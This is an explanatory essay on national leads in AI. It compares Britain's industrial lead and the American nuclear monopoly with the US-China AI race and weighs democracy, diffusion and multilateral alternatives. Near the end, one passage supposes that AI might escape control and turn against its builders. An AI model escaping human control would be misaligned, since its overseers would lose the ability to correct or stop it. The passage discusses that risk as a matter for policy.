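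The ban had helped Belgium, a competitor. Its machinery exports rose from £69,000 in 1834 to £236,000 in 1838, though 1838 was an exceptional year. An Italian buyer told Gladstone that he had sent his orders to Belgium because of the British law. In Zurich, by contrast, manufacturers had reportedly stopped making cotton machinery once Britain relaxed its rules, because they couldn't compete with Lancashire.

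Hansard records an opponent in the House of Lords replying that Britain should not give foreigners an advantage "which we might retain in our own hands". Even Gladstone accepted that the ban had seemed to work at first, and that foreigners who relied on smuggled machines had once paid 50% more. Gladstone was also arguing on behalf of machine-makers who wanted to sell abroad. But by 1843 foreigners already knew how the machines worked, and Parliament repealed the ban that month.

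American controls on AI chips have some of the same problems, including smuggling and the encouragement they give Huawei. But they have a stronger foundation, because nobody else can yet match ASML's best machines, whereas several countries had mechanics who could learn to build a spinning mule.

### Where the factories went

The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated each country's share of world manufacturing, including handicrafts. The following percentages come from a textbook table, Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide*.

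| Country or region | 1750 | 1800 | 1860 | 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 1.9 | 4.3 | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Germany | 2.9 | 3.5 | 4.9 | 13.2 |
| United States | 0.1 | 0.8 | 7.2 | 23.6 |
| China | 32.8 | 33.3 | 19.7 | 6.2 |
| South Asia | 24.5 | 19.7 | 8.6 | 1.7 |

Manufacturing per person also fell in China and India, according to Bairoch's figures in Macmillan's *A History of Western Society*. Their falling shares alone don't show this, since a country can grow while others grow faster. With Britain's level in 1900 set at 100, China fell from 8 in 1750 to 3 in 1913, and India from 7 to 2. Over the same period, Belgium rose from 9 to 88, Germany from 8 to 85, and the United States from 4 to 126, ahead of Britain's 115.

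Britain's industrial methods spread quite well to countries that could hire its workers, copy its machines and protect their new factories with tariffs. India, however, was under British rule and couldn't set its own tariffs against Lancashire cloth.

These estimates are rough because nobody surveyed workshops in eighteenth-century China. *China in World Industrialization* (van Leeuwen and Xu, 2016) uses newer statistics for the years since 1850 and reaches significantly different conclusions about China's position. India's decline also had causes besides British competition. *Mughal Decline, Climate Change, and Britain's Industrial Ascent* (Clingingsmith and Williamson, 2005) examines how much of it was due to causes within India, such as the political fragmentation that followed the decline of the Mughal Empire.

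### What caused the Great Divergence?

Historians disagree about when and why Europe pulled ahead of Asia. Kenneth Pomeranz argued in his 2000 book *The Great Divergence* that the Yangzi Delta, China's richest region, was still about as developed as Britain in 1800. A review, also titled *The Great Divergence*, considers his evidence on wages, life expectancy and consumption a powerful challenge to the idea that Europe was far ahead. Other historians have since estimated China's national income and think the gap opened earlier, around 1700. *China, Europe, and the Great Divergence* (2021) defends those estimates against a critic.

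Historians disagree about why Britain industrialised first. Pomeranz stresses Britain's luck in having coal nearby and colonies in the Americas. Robert Allen argues that British wages were high and coal was cheap, so it paid to invent machines that saved labour by burning fuel. Joel Mokyr gives more credit to skilled craftsmen and a culture that valued useful knowledge. Berg and Hudson reply that those craftsmen were responding to demand from the growing Atlantic economy, which depended on slavery in the Caribbean.

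An economic model quoted in *Britain Was Too Small*, however, suggests that Britain would have industrialised in much the same way if the Americas had not existed, because it could have bought cotton, sugar and timber elsewhere. Access to world markets in general mattered far more in the model. If a victorious France had cut Britain off from them, British income per person would have risen by only 5% between the 1760s and the 1850s, compared with an actual 45%. Berg and Hudson could reply that a model which swaps one source of cotton for another leaves out what manufacturers learned by supplying the Atlantic trade.

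This disagreement affects how one judges Britain's lead. If Britain grew rich mainly through its inventions, the harm it did abroad was largely separate from its success, but if it also needed slavery or naval power, its lead depended partly on harming other people. The judgment also depends on what would have happened without Britain's lead. A French industrial lead would probably have harmed Indian weavers at least as much, whereas several industrial powers competing for India's trade might have given Indian rulers more bargaining power.

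### Gunboats

Britain's lead made conquest much easier. Daniel Headrick's *The Tools of Empire* (1981) argues that Europeans had long had reasons to expand in Asia and Africa, but that disease, distance and armed resistance had often made expansion too difficult. Steamships, quinine against malaria, quick-firing rifles and the telegraph reduced these obstacles, so motives that had been too weak became strong enough to act on.

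In the First Opium War (1839–42), the iron steamer *Nemesis* could travel up shallow Chinese rivers and tow sailing warships. A British fleet reached the point where the Grand Canal crosses the Yangzi, threatened the grain supply to Beijing, and forced China to sign a treaty. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, an army with machine guns killed about 11,000 people and lost about 50 of its own. According to Headrick, Europeans and their descendants controlled 35% of the world's land in 1800 and 84% in 1914.

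Europe's great powers fought each other less often in that century than in the one before. Britain's lead may have helped, but the powers were also exhausted after the Napoleonic Wars and had agreed to hold regular conferences. They still fought several wars, including the Crimean War of 1853–56, in which Britain took part. A much larger war began in 1914, by which time Germany had almost caught up with Britain. *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers* (Ding, 2021) notes that some scholars consider Britain's industrial decline the ultimate cause of the First World War.

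A country can keep the peace with its equals while attacking countries that can't fight back. Judging Britain's lead only by whether the great powers stayed at peace would leave out most of the wars that lead made possible. This suggests judging a lead in AI by how the leading country treats both weak states and its main rival.

### The workers who waited

Most British workers gained little during the first two generations of the Industrial Revolution. Allen estimates in *Engels' Pause* (2009) that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Most of the gains went to the owners of capital. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. Other historians, such as Gregory Clark, have estimated faster wage growth in the early decades, but few think that wages kept pace with output.

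Safety also came late. Cotton mills had employed young children for about 60 years before the Factory Act of 1833 barred children under nine from most textile mills and appointed inspectors. Mill owners warned that shorter hours would give the trade to foreign competitors, although Britain was further ahead of its rivals then than the United States is in AI now. Even with that lead, Britain became more cautious only after reformers and workers pressed for change.

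### A weapon before it was an industry

Steam engines pumped water out of British mines from 1712, more than a century before they powered gunboats in China. Nuclear fission was used in war first. The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, and the first nuclear power station to supply a grid opened in the Soviet Union in 1954.

The order affected who controlled the technology. Thousands of private firms owned steam engines, and machine-makers campaigned against the export ban because they wanted foreign customers. The American government owned the bomb, and no company stood to gain from selling it abroad. Uranium was also scarce and hard to process, which gave governments a material they could count and guard.

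In March 1946, a committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed a way for the United States to give up its nuclear monopoly. An international agency would own or run every dangerous activity, from uranium mines to large reactors. Inspectors would not have to work out whether a country was secretly using a large reactor to make bombs, because running one at all would break the rules.

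Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a revised plan to the United Nations in June. It added swift punishment for violators, which the great powers could not veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only after the controls were working. Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that countries first ban and destroy nuclear weapons and then discuss controls. He also insisted on keeping the veto. In December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission backed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not proceed without Soviet agreement.

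Each side wanted the other to take the first irreversible step, an example of the commitment problem. The American plan required the Soviet Union to admit inspectors and give up its own research while the United States still had bombs. The Soviet plan required the United States to give up its advantage in return for a promise. The United States also tested two bombs in the Pacific during the talks, which probably made agreement harder. But Stalin had already ordered an all-out effort to build a Soviet bomb, and he had spies in the American programme, so he might have refused any plan that stopped him.

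### Why America did not use its monopoly to conquer

Some people thought the United States should use or threaten force before it lost its nuclear lead. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, suggested that if the country were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's attempt to build a bomb. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned against nuclear weapons, argued that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of them. In 1950, after the first Soviet test, the US navy secretary called publicly for a war to compel peace. The government disowned his speech, and its main strategy paper that year rejected preventive war.

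The United States had practical reasons for holding back. It had only about nine bombs in mid-1946 and 13 a year later, and crews needed days to assemble one. The Soviet army could have occupied much of Western Europe in response, and the American armed forces had shrunk from about 12 million people to fewer than 2 million. Truman also had moral reasons. After Nagasaki, he told his cabinet that he had stopped the atomic bombing because he couldn't bear to wipe out another 100,000 people.

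Nobody can tell how much the moral reasons would have mattered if the practical ones had been weaker. A leader with 1,000 bombs and a defence against the Soviet army would have been much more tempted to use its advantage. The nuclear monopoly is therefore reassuring about advantages that are small or hard to use, but less so about a decisive one.

The atomic monopoly gave the United States surprisingly little influence. The Soviet Union tightened its control of Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin in 1948, and Truman responded with an airlift of food and coal. American intelligence expected the first Soviet bomb around 1953, but it came in August 1949. Britain, France and China followed by 1964.

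### Atoms for Peace

President Eisenhower offered a different bargain in December 1953, after the American monopoly had ended. Under his Atoms for Peace programme, the United States would give other countries research reactors, fuel and training. In return, those countries would promise to use this help only for peaceful purposes and accept safeguards, meaning records of nuclear material and inspections to check those records. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, took over much of this checking. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 extended the bargain, and the countries that already had nuclear weapons promised to work towards disarmament.

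Sharing civilian nuclear technology had mixed results. India used a Canadian reactor and American heavy water, both supplied for peaceful purposes, to make the plutonium for its first nuclear test in 1974. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes. Nicholas Miller, another political scientist, disputes the link. He argues that countries with nuclear power stations rarely go on to build weapons, partly because outsiders watch them and could cut off their supplies.

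President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Safeguards and American promises to defend allies probably helped keep the number low. The offer of wealth was less successful, since many poor countries got a research reactor but no nuclear electricity.

Eisenhower made the offer from a weaker position than Baruch's, since the Soviet Union already had the bomb. It may have worked better because countries could join without trusting the United States to disarm, and they got something useful at once.

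### Do inventors or users gain power?

Britain and the United States both guarded their inventions because they believed the first country to have them would gain the most. Ding, a political scientist, thinks national power has depended more on how widely a country uses a technology than on having it first.

Ding contrasts two theories of how countries rise. In the "leading sector" theory, a country dominates a new industry, such as cotton or chemicals, and collects monopoly profits until others catch up. In Ding's theory, a country spreads a general-purpose technology through its whole economy. Such a technology keeps improving, has uses in almost every industry, and prompts further inventions in the industries that adopt it. The gains come late and appear in many parts of the economy at once.

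| Period | Industry that usually gets the credit | What Ding credits | Who gained most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | Cotton textiles | Iron machinery in many trades | Britain |
| 1870–1914 | Chemicals, electricity and steel | Machine tools that made interchangeable parts | United States |
| 1960–2000 | Consumer electronics and semiconductors | Computers, especially in service businesses | United States, not Japan |

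In the second and most detailed case, Germany made over 85% of the world's synthetic dyes in 1913 and had many of the best chemists. Britain built better machine tools than the United States. But in 1907, American factories used more than twice as much machine power per hour of work as British ones and 2.8 times as much as German ones. American firms pioneered fewer than a third of the important innovations in steel, electricity, chemicals and cars, according to a review quoted by the publisher of Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*.

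Ding thinks education made the difference. The United States had six engineering schools in 1862 and 126 in 1917, and in 1906 it had about ten times as many engineering students as Britain. Most were ordinary engineers who could adapt a machine to a new factory.

He uses Japan to test what happens when a country dominates new industries but adopts the technology less widely. Japanese firms led in consumer electronics and parts of the chip industry, and many Americans expected Japan to overtake them. But Japanese service companies made less use of computers than American ones did. Japan's annual growth in productivity (output from a given amount of labour and capital) fell from 2.4% between 1983 and 1991 to 0.2% in the 1990s.

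These gains took a long time to arrive. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power in American factories in 1899 and 55% in 1919, although practical generators had existed since the 1870s. In Stanford HAI's *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal about the U.S.-China Race* (2022), Ding suggested that AI might take about four decades to affect national productivity. He thought the United States was better placed than China to spread the technology.

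Daniel Drezner, an expert on international politics, makes the most serious criticism in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of reviews of Ding's book. He accepts much of the history but argues that the theory works only in hindsight, because it gives governments little guidance unless people can identify a general-purpose technology in advance. He also finds too little politics in the theory, since a new technology creates losers who may try to block it.

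Ding replies that researchers can measure how general a technology is by counting the different kinds of patents that refer to it. This measure helps only partly, since a technology can appear in many patents and still disappoint. The first half of Drezner's criticism now matters less for AI, because people already use AI in a very wide range of jobs. It is harder to know whether AI will spread as slowly as electricity did. It is also unclear whether the United States leads in adoption, given its modest rank in Microsoft's estimates, though Ding is more interested in whether companies reorganise their work than in how many people use AI.

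If Ding is right, a country loses less than its leaders fear when its inventions spread abroad, because much of its advantage lies in its schools, engineers and businesses, which a rival can't smuggle out like machine parts.

### How long did poor countries wait?

Ding compares countries that were already among the most advanced. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), by the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, measures how long technologies took to reach other countries too. It covers 15 technologies in 166 countries and finds that, on average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. Differences in these delays explained at least a quarter of the differences in income per person between countries.

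Countries now wait much less time for new technologies. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018), Comin and Martí Mestieri estimate average lags of roughly 120 years for steamships and mechanical spindles, 50 for the telephone, 14 for personal computers and 7 for the internet. The gap in lags between poor and rich countries has also been narrowing.

But incomes have not converged in the same way, because they also depend on how intensively a country uses a technology once it arrives. Suppose one country gets electricity in 1900 and another in 1950. If the second eventually uses it as intensively as the first, it is only 50 years behind, but if its use levels off at a third of the first country's, it never catches up. Comin and Mestieri found that this gap in intensity of use has widened over time. Slow arrival explains much of the divergence in incomes in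 the nineteenth century, and less intensive use explains the divergence in the twentieth.

Within months, AI chatbots were available in much of the world to anyone with a phone and an internet connection. Comin's results suggest that this fast arrival is weak evidence that countries will share the wealth from AI. It matters more whether a firm in Ghana ends up using AI in as much of its work as a firm in Germany does.

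### What carries over to AI, and what may not

Several lessons seem likely to survive the change of technology:

- A ban on exports can buy time, but it also gives foreigners a reason to build their own industry. The leader should decide in advance what it wants the time for.
- Governments are bad at predicting how long a lead will last, so a plan that needs several more years of superiority is risky.
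- Offers of access work best when the recipient gets something soon and inspectors can check the conditions.
- Owners may get most of the early gains even in the leading country.

The first reason to doubt the comparison with AI is speed. Britain's share of world manufacturing grew by about 2% a year between 1750 and 1860, which gave Belgium and the United States decades to learn from Britain. In an intelligence explosion, a rival might have only months. Schools and factory inspection also took decades to develop, and similar institutions for AI might arrive after the main decisions have been made.

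Wages may not follow the same path with AI either. British workers eventually gained because factories still needed them, which let them bargain, strike and later win the vote. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, who also reviewed Ding's book, ask whether AI is a special case because it replaces workers so quickly and might spread by copying itself. If AI can do nearly all work, owners may never need to raise wages, and an empire may not need the cooperation of the people it rules. Britain ruled India with the help of Indian soldiers and officials, and ruling became much harder when it could no longer rely on them.

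AI models are also far easier to copy than anything Britain or the United States tried to protect. Philadelphia's stolen spinning mule was useless without a mechanic, but someone who steals a model's weights can run it on suitable chips the same day. The chips are more like uranium equipment, because few companies can make them and governments can try to track them. A leader may therefore find it much easier to control how many copies of a model its rivals run than whether they have it at all.

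The greatest difference is that AI might escape control. When a steam boiler exploded, it killed people nearby, and engineers could then study the wreck. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but they could calculate that it wouldn't. No comparable calculation exists for a superintelligent AI. We can't learn much from either earlier lead about how a country would behave if its own technology might turn against it. Safety measures introduced slowly, after the harm was done, were barely adequate for cotton mills and could fail completely for AI.

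| Criterion | Britain's industrial lead | American nuclear monopoly, 1945–49 |
|---|---|---|
| Peace between great powers | Fewer great-power wars than in the previous century, but not none; many colonial wars | No war with the Soviet Union, but a crisis over Berlin and the start of an arms race |
| Safe development | Weak at first; effective factory inspection began only in 1833 | No agreed international controls; most safeguards came after the monopoly ended |
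| No lock-in | Rivals caught up within about a century, but colonial rule lasted much longer | The monopoly ended after four years |
| Shared prosperity | Good for much of Europe and North America, eventually including workers; bad for Indian and Chinese manufacturing | Little to share at the time; later civilian benefits were uneven |

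## Which country's lead would do best, and would the world do better with none?

Nineteenth-century Britain had an elected parliament, independent courts and a fairly free press, yet it fought China over the opium trade and ruled Indians without their consent. Freedom at home doesn't guarantee decent behaviour abroad. But which country leads in AI may still matter a great deal, because AI could change what governments can do to their own people as well as to foreigners.

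### The case for democracies

Dictatorships need a lot of people to carry out repression. East Germany's secret police employed about 90,000 people and used more than 150,000 informers to watch a population of 16 million. At that rate, China would need more than 20 million officers and informers. Anthropic argues that AI could remove this limit on repression. In Xinjiang, Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric data and surveillance of communications to monitor people on a scale that human officers couldn't manage alone. Better AI would make this monitoring cheaper and more thorough. China has also exported such technology to other authoritarian governments, so a Chinese lead could strengthen repression in many countries.

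Anthropic also argues that even a short lead gives a government a military opportunity, because it can put a new AI capability to use within weeks. Anthropic's Mythos Preview model can find software vulnerabilities and link them into attacks without human help. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it against American infrastructure. People in Beijing can make the same argument about an American company building it first. One Chinese security analyst compared China to an army still sharpening its swords while the other side brought out an automatic gun.

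Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* for a democratic lead in AI. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technology was in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition lost 292 people in that war, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000. He argues that a dictator with that advantage could conquer other countries and police his own with robots that never disobey.

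Aschenbrenner says he believes in democracy because he doesn't know what the right values are, so he trusts systems that let people experiment, compete and correct their mistakes. Someone in Brazil or India could accept that reason, since it doesn't assume that American values are the right ones. But a decisive American lead would end competition between states, and foreigners can't vote an American government out. The argument is therefore a better reason to stop a dictatorship from dominating the world than to let a democracy do it.

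### How do the two countries treat other states?

In his newsletter Nonzero in February 2026, the journalist Robert Wright accepts for the sake of argument that China is more authoritarian and that this makes a Chinese lead worrying, but he asks why an American lead isn't worrying too. He suggests judging both countries by whether they obey the United Nations Charter's ban on attacking other states. By his count, the United States broke it in Grenada (1983), Panama (1989), Serbia (1999), Iraq (2003 and 2020), Iran (2025) and Venezuela (2026). China hasn't launched a military assault on a sovereign country since it invaded Vietnam in 1979.

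Wright imagines a visitor from another planet who has watched the United States and China for 50 years and must guess which would do more damage if it suddenly dominated the world. He doesn't think the visitor would obviously say China. Events since then have strengthened his case. By late September, the United States and Israel had been at war in Iran for nearly seven months, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*.

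His count leaves out smaller Chinese uses of force. Chinese forces killed 64 Vietnamese at a disputed reef in 1988, and at least 20 Indian soldiers died in a border fight with Chinese troops in 2020. China also refuses to rule out invading Taiwan. For most of this period, its armed forces could do little far from home, so its restraint may be partly due to weakness.

The American record is better evidence than China's of how a dominant country behaves, because the United States came close to military dominance after the Soviet Union collapsed. It invaded Iraq, where well over 100,000 civilians then died violently. It also defended many weaker countries and left most others alone. Political scientists have found that democracies very rarely fight one another, but that is mainly reassuring to other democracies. People outside both countries therefore know a good deal about what an American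 lead might mean for them, some of it bad, but very little about what a Chinese lead might mean.

### How secure is American democracy?

The case for an American lead assumes that the United States will still be a democracy when its AI is much more powerful. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties out of 100, gave China 9 and the United States 84 for 2024, before Donald Trump returned to office. The American score had been 94 in 2010. CNA points out that Trump showed Xi Jinping the American constitution in September 2026, a week after banning three major US media outlets. But American voters can inflict losses on the ruling party, which Chinese voters cannot do to the Communist Party. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that Trump's party suffered losses in that November's elections.

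The two countries also still treat their own people very differently. In 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that China's detention of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang might amount to crimes against humanity, a finding that Beijing rejects.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is harder to interpret. Anthropic wanted assurances that the government would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government would accept no restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. The Next Web reports that a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one in September 2026. A month earlier, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a California court had found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The dispute weakens the claim that elected governments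 will accept limits on how they use AI. But a Chinese company would be very unlikely to sue the army over such limits, and even less likely to win.

A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much the health of American democracy matters. Suppose a world led by a free country rates 8 out of 10 and a world led by an unfree one rates 3. If the United States has a 75% chance of staying free and China has a 10% chance of becoming free, the expected rating is 6.75 for an American lead and 3.5 for a Chinese one. If the American chance falls to 50%, the expected rating for an American lead drops to 5.5, which is still much higher than for a Chinese one.

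But suppose a rough balance between the two countries rates 6. An American lead then rates higher only if the United States has more than a 60% chance of staying free. Someone who became much more pessimistic about American democracy could therefore still prefer an American lead to a Chinese one, but conclude that neither country should get far ahead.

### What does the Chinese government say it wants?

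China's government describes AI as something countries should share. Its foreign ministry's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) calls AI "an international public good that benefits humanity". At a conference in July 2026, Xi announced a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, lists Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Laos and Kazakhstan among WAICO's 29 founding members. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told the conference that a handful of countries or companies can't govern AI and that every nation needs a say.

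China also offered practical help. A government plan published that week covers support for open-source development and access to data and computing power, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). WAM's *Chinese President calls for equitable global AI governance* (2026) reports that Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, AI cooperation centres with regional groups such as the African Union, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries.

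A government in Africa or South-East Asia might reasonably find China's offer more attractive than America's. Chinese companies already let people download strong models for free. Dario Amodei's 2024 proposal for an alliance of democracies would have offered authoritarian countries a share of AI's benefits if they became democratic, and confronted them with a superior military if they didn't.

The promises are small, however. Spread across 100 countries, 5,000 training places over five years come to ten per country per year. Free models are worth far more, and WAM reports over 10 billion downloads of them. But the pledges would not oblige Chinese companies to keep giving models away if China took the lead. Xi's call for "secure and controllable" AI could also mean either protecting humanity from AI or protecting the Party from its critics.

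### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Many American politicians assume that China is trying to build superintelligence first. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how American companies encouraged this belief. The article draws on a paper co-written by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. Rendall and colleagues also cited his doubts that China is racing, so the article and their work should count as one piece of evidence.

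China's government set a goal in 2017 of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. That year, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was just a sales pitch. In 2018, Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that limits on uses such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. Two defence suppliers, Palantir and Scale AI, urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China, and both won large contracts.

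Later, companies and investors used the same argument against regulation. In 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz claimed that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its proposals for Trump's AI plan, including in a request for looser copyright rules. Aschenbrenner started an investment fund shortly after publishing his essays, and it now manages more than $1.5 billion, mostly in energy, chips and data centres.

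A claim can be true even if people profit from it, so the evidence about China matters more than who profits. According to Transformer, China's main AI strategy, AI+, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence and aims to spread AI through industry, raise growth and cope with an ageing population. The five-year plan published in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government also hasn't gathered the country's chips into one large project, as a serious attempt to build AGI first would probably require. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba say they want to build AGI, but Zhipu has raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI.

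*America and China are stuck in different AI races* (Rapley, 2026) compares the United States to a sprinter and China to a marathon runner. This doesn't mean China would agree to slow down. As Rapley describes Beijing's attitude, the Americans are welcome to restrain their own companies if they fear what those companies are building, but China will carry on.

This evidence has limits. A country that can't buy enough chips for a sprint will naturally emphasise efficiency and practical uses, and it might change its plans if it had more. A secret programme wouldn't appear in a published strategy. China can also get powerful AI without racing while its companies follow American ones so closely. The evidence is therefore a good reply to the claim that China would surge far ahead if America paused, but it gives little reason to doubt that China will have superintelligence soon after America does.

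Talk of an AI race could also be self-fulfilling. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* notes that Amodei warned in 2017 that an American race with China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes", and that he now strongly supports staying ahead. Transformer reported that a Chinese participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai complained that Trump's AI plan, which opens by announcing a race for global dominance, had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules.

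### What if one country's lead became permanent?

Which country leads would matter most if the leader gained a decisive strategic advantage and controlled the long-term future. Some people who think about that future in broadly utilitarian terms still prefer an American lead, but they accept more of the opposing arguments than politicians do.

They concede, for example, that people might live fairly well under permanent Communist Party rule. Superintelligent planning could prevent disasters such as the famine of the Great Leap Forward. Rulers who knew that nobody could overthrow them might also tolerate more protest. The hope for more tolerance is weak, because entrenched authoritarian governments have rarely relaxed much, and freedom of speech is worth less when it can't change anything.

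A utilitarian might also say that the Uyghurs and Tibetans whom China persecutes today are few compared with the trillions of people who could eventually live. But the persecution might end only because the government had finished assimilating them. Anyone who values rights or cultural diversity for their own sake would count that as a serious loss. So would many utilitarians who doubt that a government capable of such persecution would treat new kinds of minds kindly.

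The stronger objection to Chinese dominance is that it could hinder moral progress. If MacAskill is right that a comfortable future could still fall far short of the best one, people need to be able to discover that their values are wrong. Many of the campaigns against slavery, for women's rights and for animals grew in countries where campaigners could publish and organise. The obstacle in China seems to be its system of government rather than its culture, since Taiwan shares much of that culture and became a democracy that legalised same-sex marriage.

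However, free countries are also good at preserving bad ideas. American farms keep billions of animals in miserable conditions, and many Americans believe that some people deserve to suffer forever in hell. American pluralism also might not survive AGI. Copies of a single AI system might end up running most of the economy because that was the cheapest option. Or groups might leave with their own AI and computing power and set up societies in space, where nobody could stop them from mistreating digital minds.

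The safety argument for an American lead depends on the United States being ahead today. Western researchers have done most of the work on loss of control, but that is partly because Western companies lead in AI generally. More importantly, China would have to overtake the United States, so its lead would probably be narrow and both countries would be hurrying. The United States could build a larger lead and use some of it for safety, though Trump has refused to. China might have a safety advantage if its government put all its developers under central control, because they would stop racing one another, though this would also concentrate power.

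The effect on the risk of war is unclear. Organski's theory implies that the risk rises if China overtakes America, and Powell's implies that it rises if the American lead suddenly grows.

Overall, an American lead seems better than a Chinese one, mainly because of moral progress and the countries' starting positions. But the difference is smaller and less certain than American politicians suggest, and it doesn't show that the United States should dominate the world.

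### What about everyone else?

Most people live outside the United States and China. In the TIME essay *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, Cornell computer scientist Vashistha (2026) argues that these people deserve a say in what AI is for and how governments control it. Their schools and hospitals are starting to use AI, but people elsewhere decide which languages it supports and what counts as safe. Newsroom America's *TIME Essay Warns AI Race Leaves Most of the World Behind* (2026) gives some of his evidence. In a study of more than 10,000 researchers who published at a leading AI conference in 2025, three-quarters worked for employers in the United States or China. The two countries also accounted for about 70% of the electricity that data centres used in 2024.

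In June 2026, customers abroad suddenly lost access to two American AI models. The US government had ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check nationalities in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the order, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). The writer Mehran Gul said in an interview that Europeans had realised they were "at best renters" of American technology (Hindustan Times, *The AI rationale is shifting, to cost and trust*, 2026). Days after the suspension, the Chinese company Zhipu, also called Z.ai, released GLM-5.2, which anyone could download and keep.

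Washington may also be asking countries to choose sides. Pax Silica is an American-led agreement on supply chains for chips, minerals and AI, with 24 signatories. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter that says members can't also belong to "duplicative initiatives" with conflicting expectations. Reuters, which obtained the draft, couldn't establish whether Washington would send it. The obvious target is WAICO, and Kazakhstan has signed up to both WAICO and Pax Silica. The wording could also cover a project that Europe and Japan set up without China.

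*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), published by Oxford University's AI governance group, describes these countries as facing a choice between dependency and weakness. If they adopt American or Chinese AI, the supplier can raise prices, copy sensitive data or threaten to cut them off. If they avoid foreign AI, their economies and armed forces may fall behind.

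The choice matters less while there are two good suppliers. A Korean hospital that can switch to a downloaded Chinese model loses much less if Washington cuts off its access to an American one. Many governments may therefore prefer American values but still benefit from China staying close behind. Some also have bargaining power, since the American AI industry depends on Dutch chipmaking machines, Japanese materials and Korean memory.

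### Would any of the alternatives be better?

The table is a rough judgement of three alternatives to a large national lead.

| Alternative | Peace between great powers | Safe development | No lock-in | Shared prosperity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The United States and China stay nearly level | Neither expects to dominate, but each may fear a sudden breakthrough | Little time for caution | One country can't easily dominate, but each could entrench its own system | Rival sellers keep prices low |
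| Other countries build frontier AI together | Little threat to either power at first | Better if the project sets an example, worse if it joins the race | More countries can inspect and resist the leaders | Good for members, uncertain for others |
| The United States and China agree on limits and can check them | Good while both comply, dangerous if one can secretly get ahead | Much more time for research | Good if the limits also apply to governments and people can revise them | Some benefits arrive later |

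The current situation is closest to near parity, which is good for customers. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports that four of the six most-used models in April 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, were Chinese. Data from Cursor, a programming tool, showed that the most popular model changed nearly every month in 2025.

The main problem with near parity is safety, because a country with a small lead and a bitter rival has little room for caution. But in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a lead of only 0.1 would be enough for complete safety if enmity fell to 0.1. Two level countries that trust each other could therefore be safer than a country with a large lead and a bitter enemy. Today's combination of a small lead and much suspicion is worse than either of these.

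### Could other countries build their own?

Abecassis and colleagues want a group of countries outside the two leaders to build frontier AI together, as European countries did with Airbus. The group would have a few central laboratories, share costs and licences among its members, and let appointed managers make quick decisions. It would bet on new methods and on reliable AI for customers such as hospitals and governments, who care about trust as well as performance, and wouldn't try to match American spending.

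The biggest obstacle is money. The blueprint projects that from 2025 to 2028, the cost of a leading training run will rise from about $0.5 billion to $6.6 billion, and that of a leading cluster of chips from $3 billion to about $20 billion. A group of rich countries could afford that. But in October 2025, the United States had computing power equal to about 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips, China had 231,000, and the other six members of the G7 had 79,000 combined. The blueprint assumed that Europe would have five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 chips each by 2027, but the European Commission only invited bids for them in July 2026. The whole programme might reach €30 billion, while Brookings expects five American companies to spend about 20 times as much in 2026.

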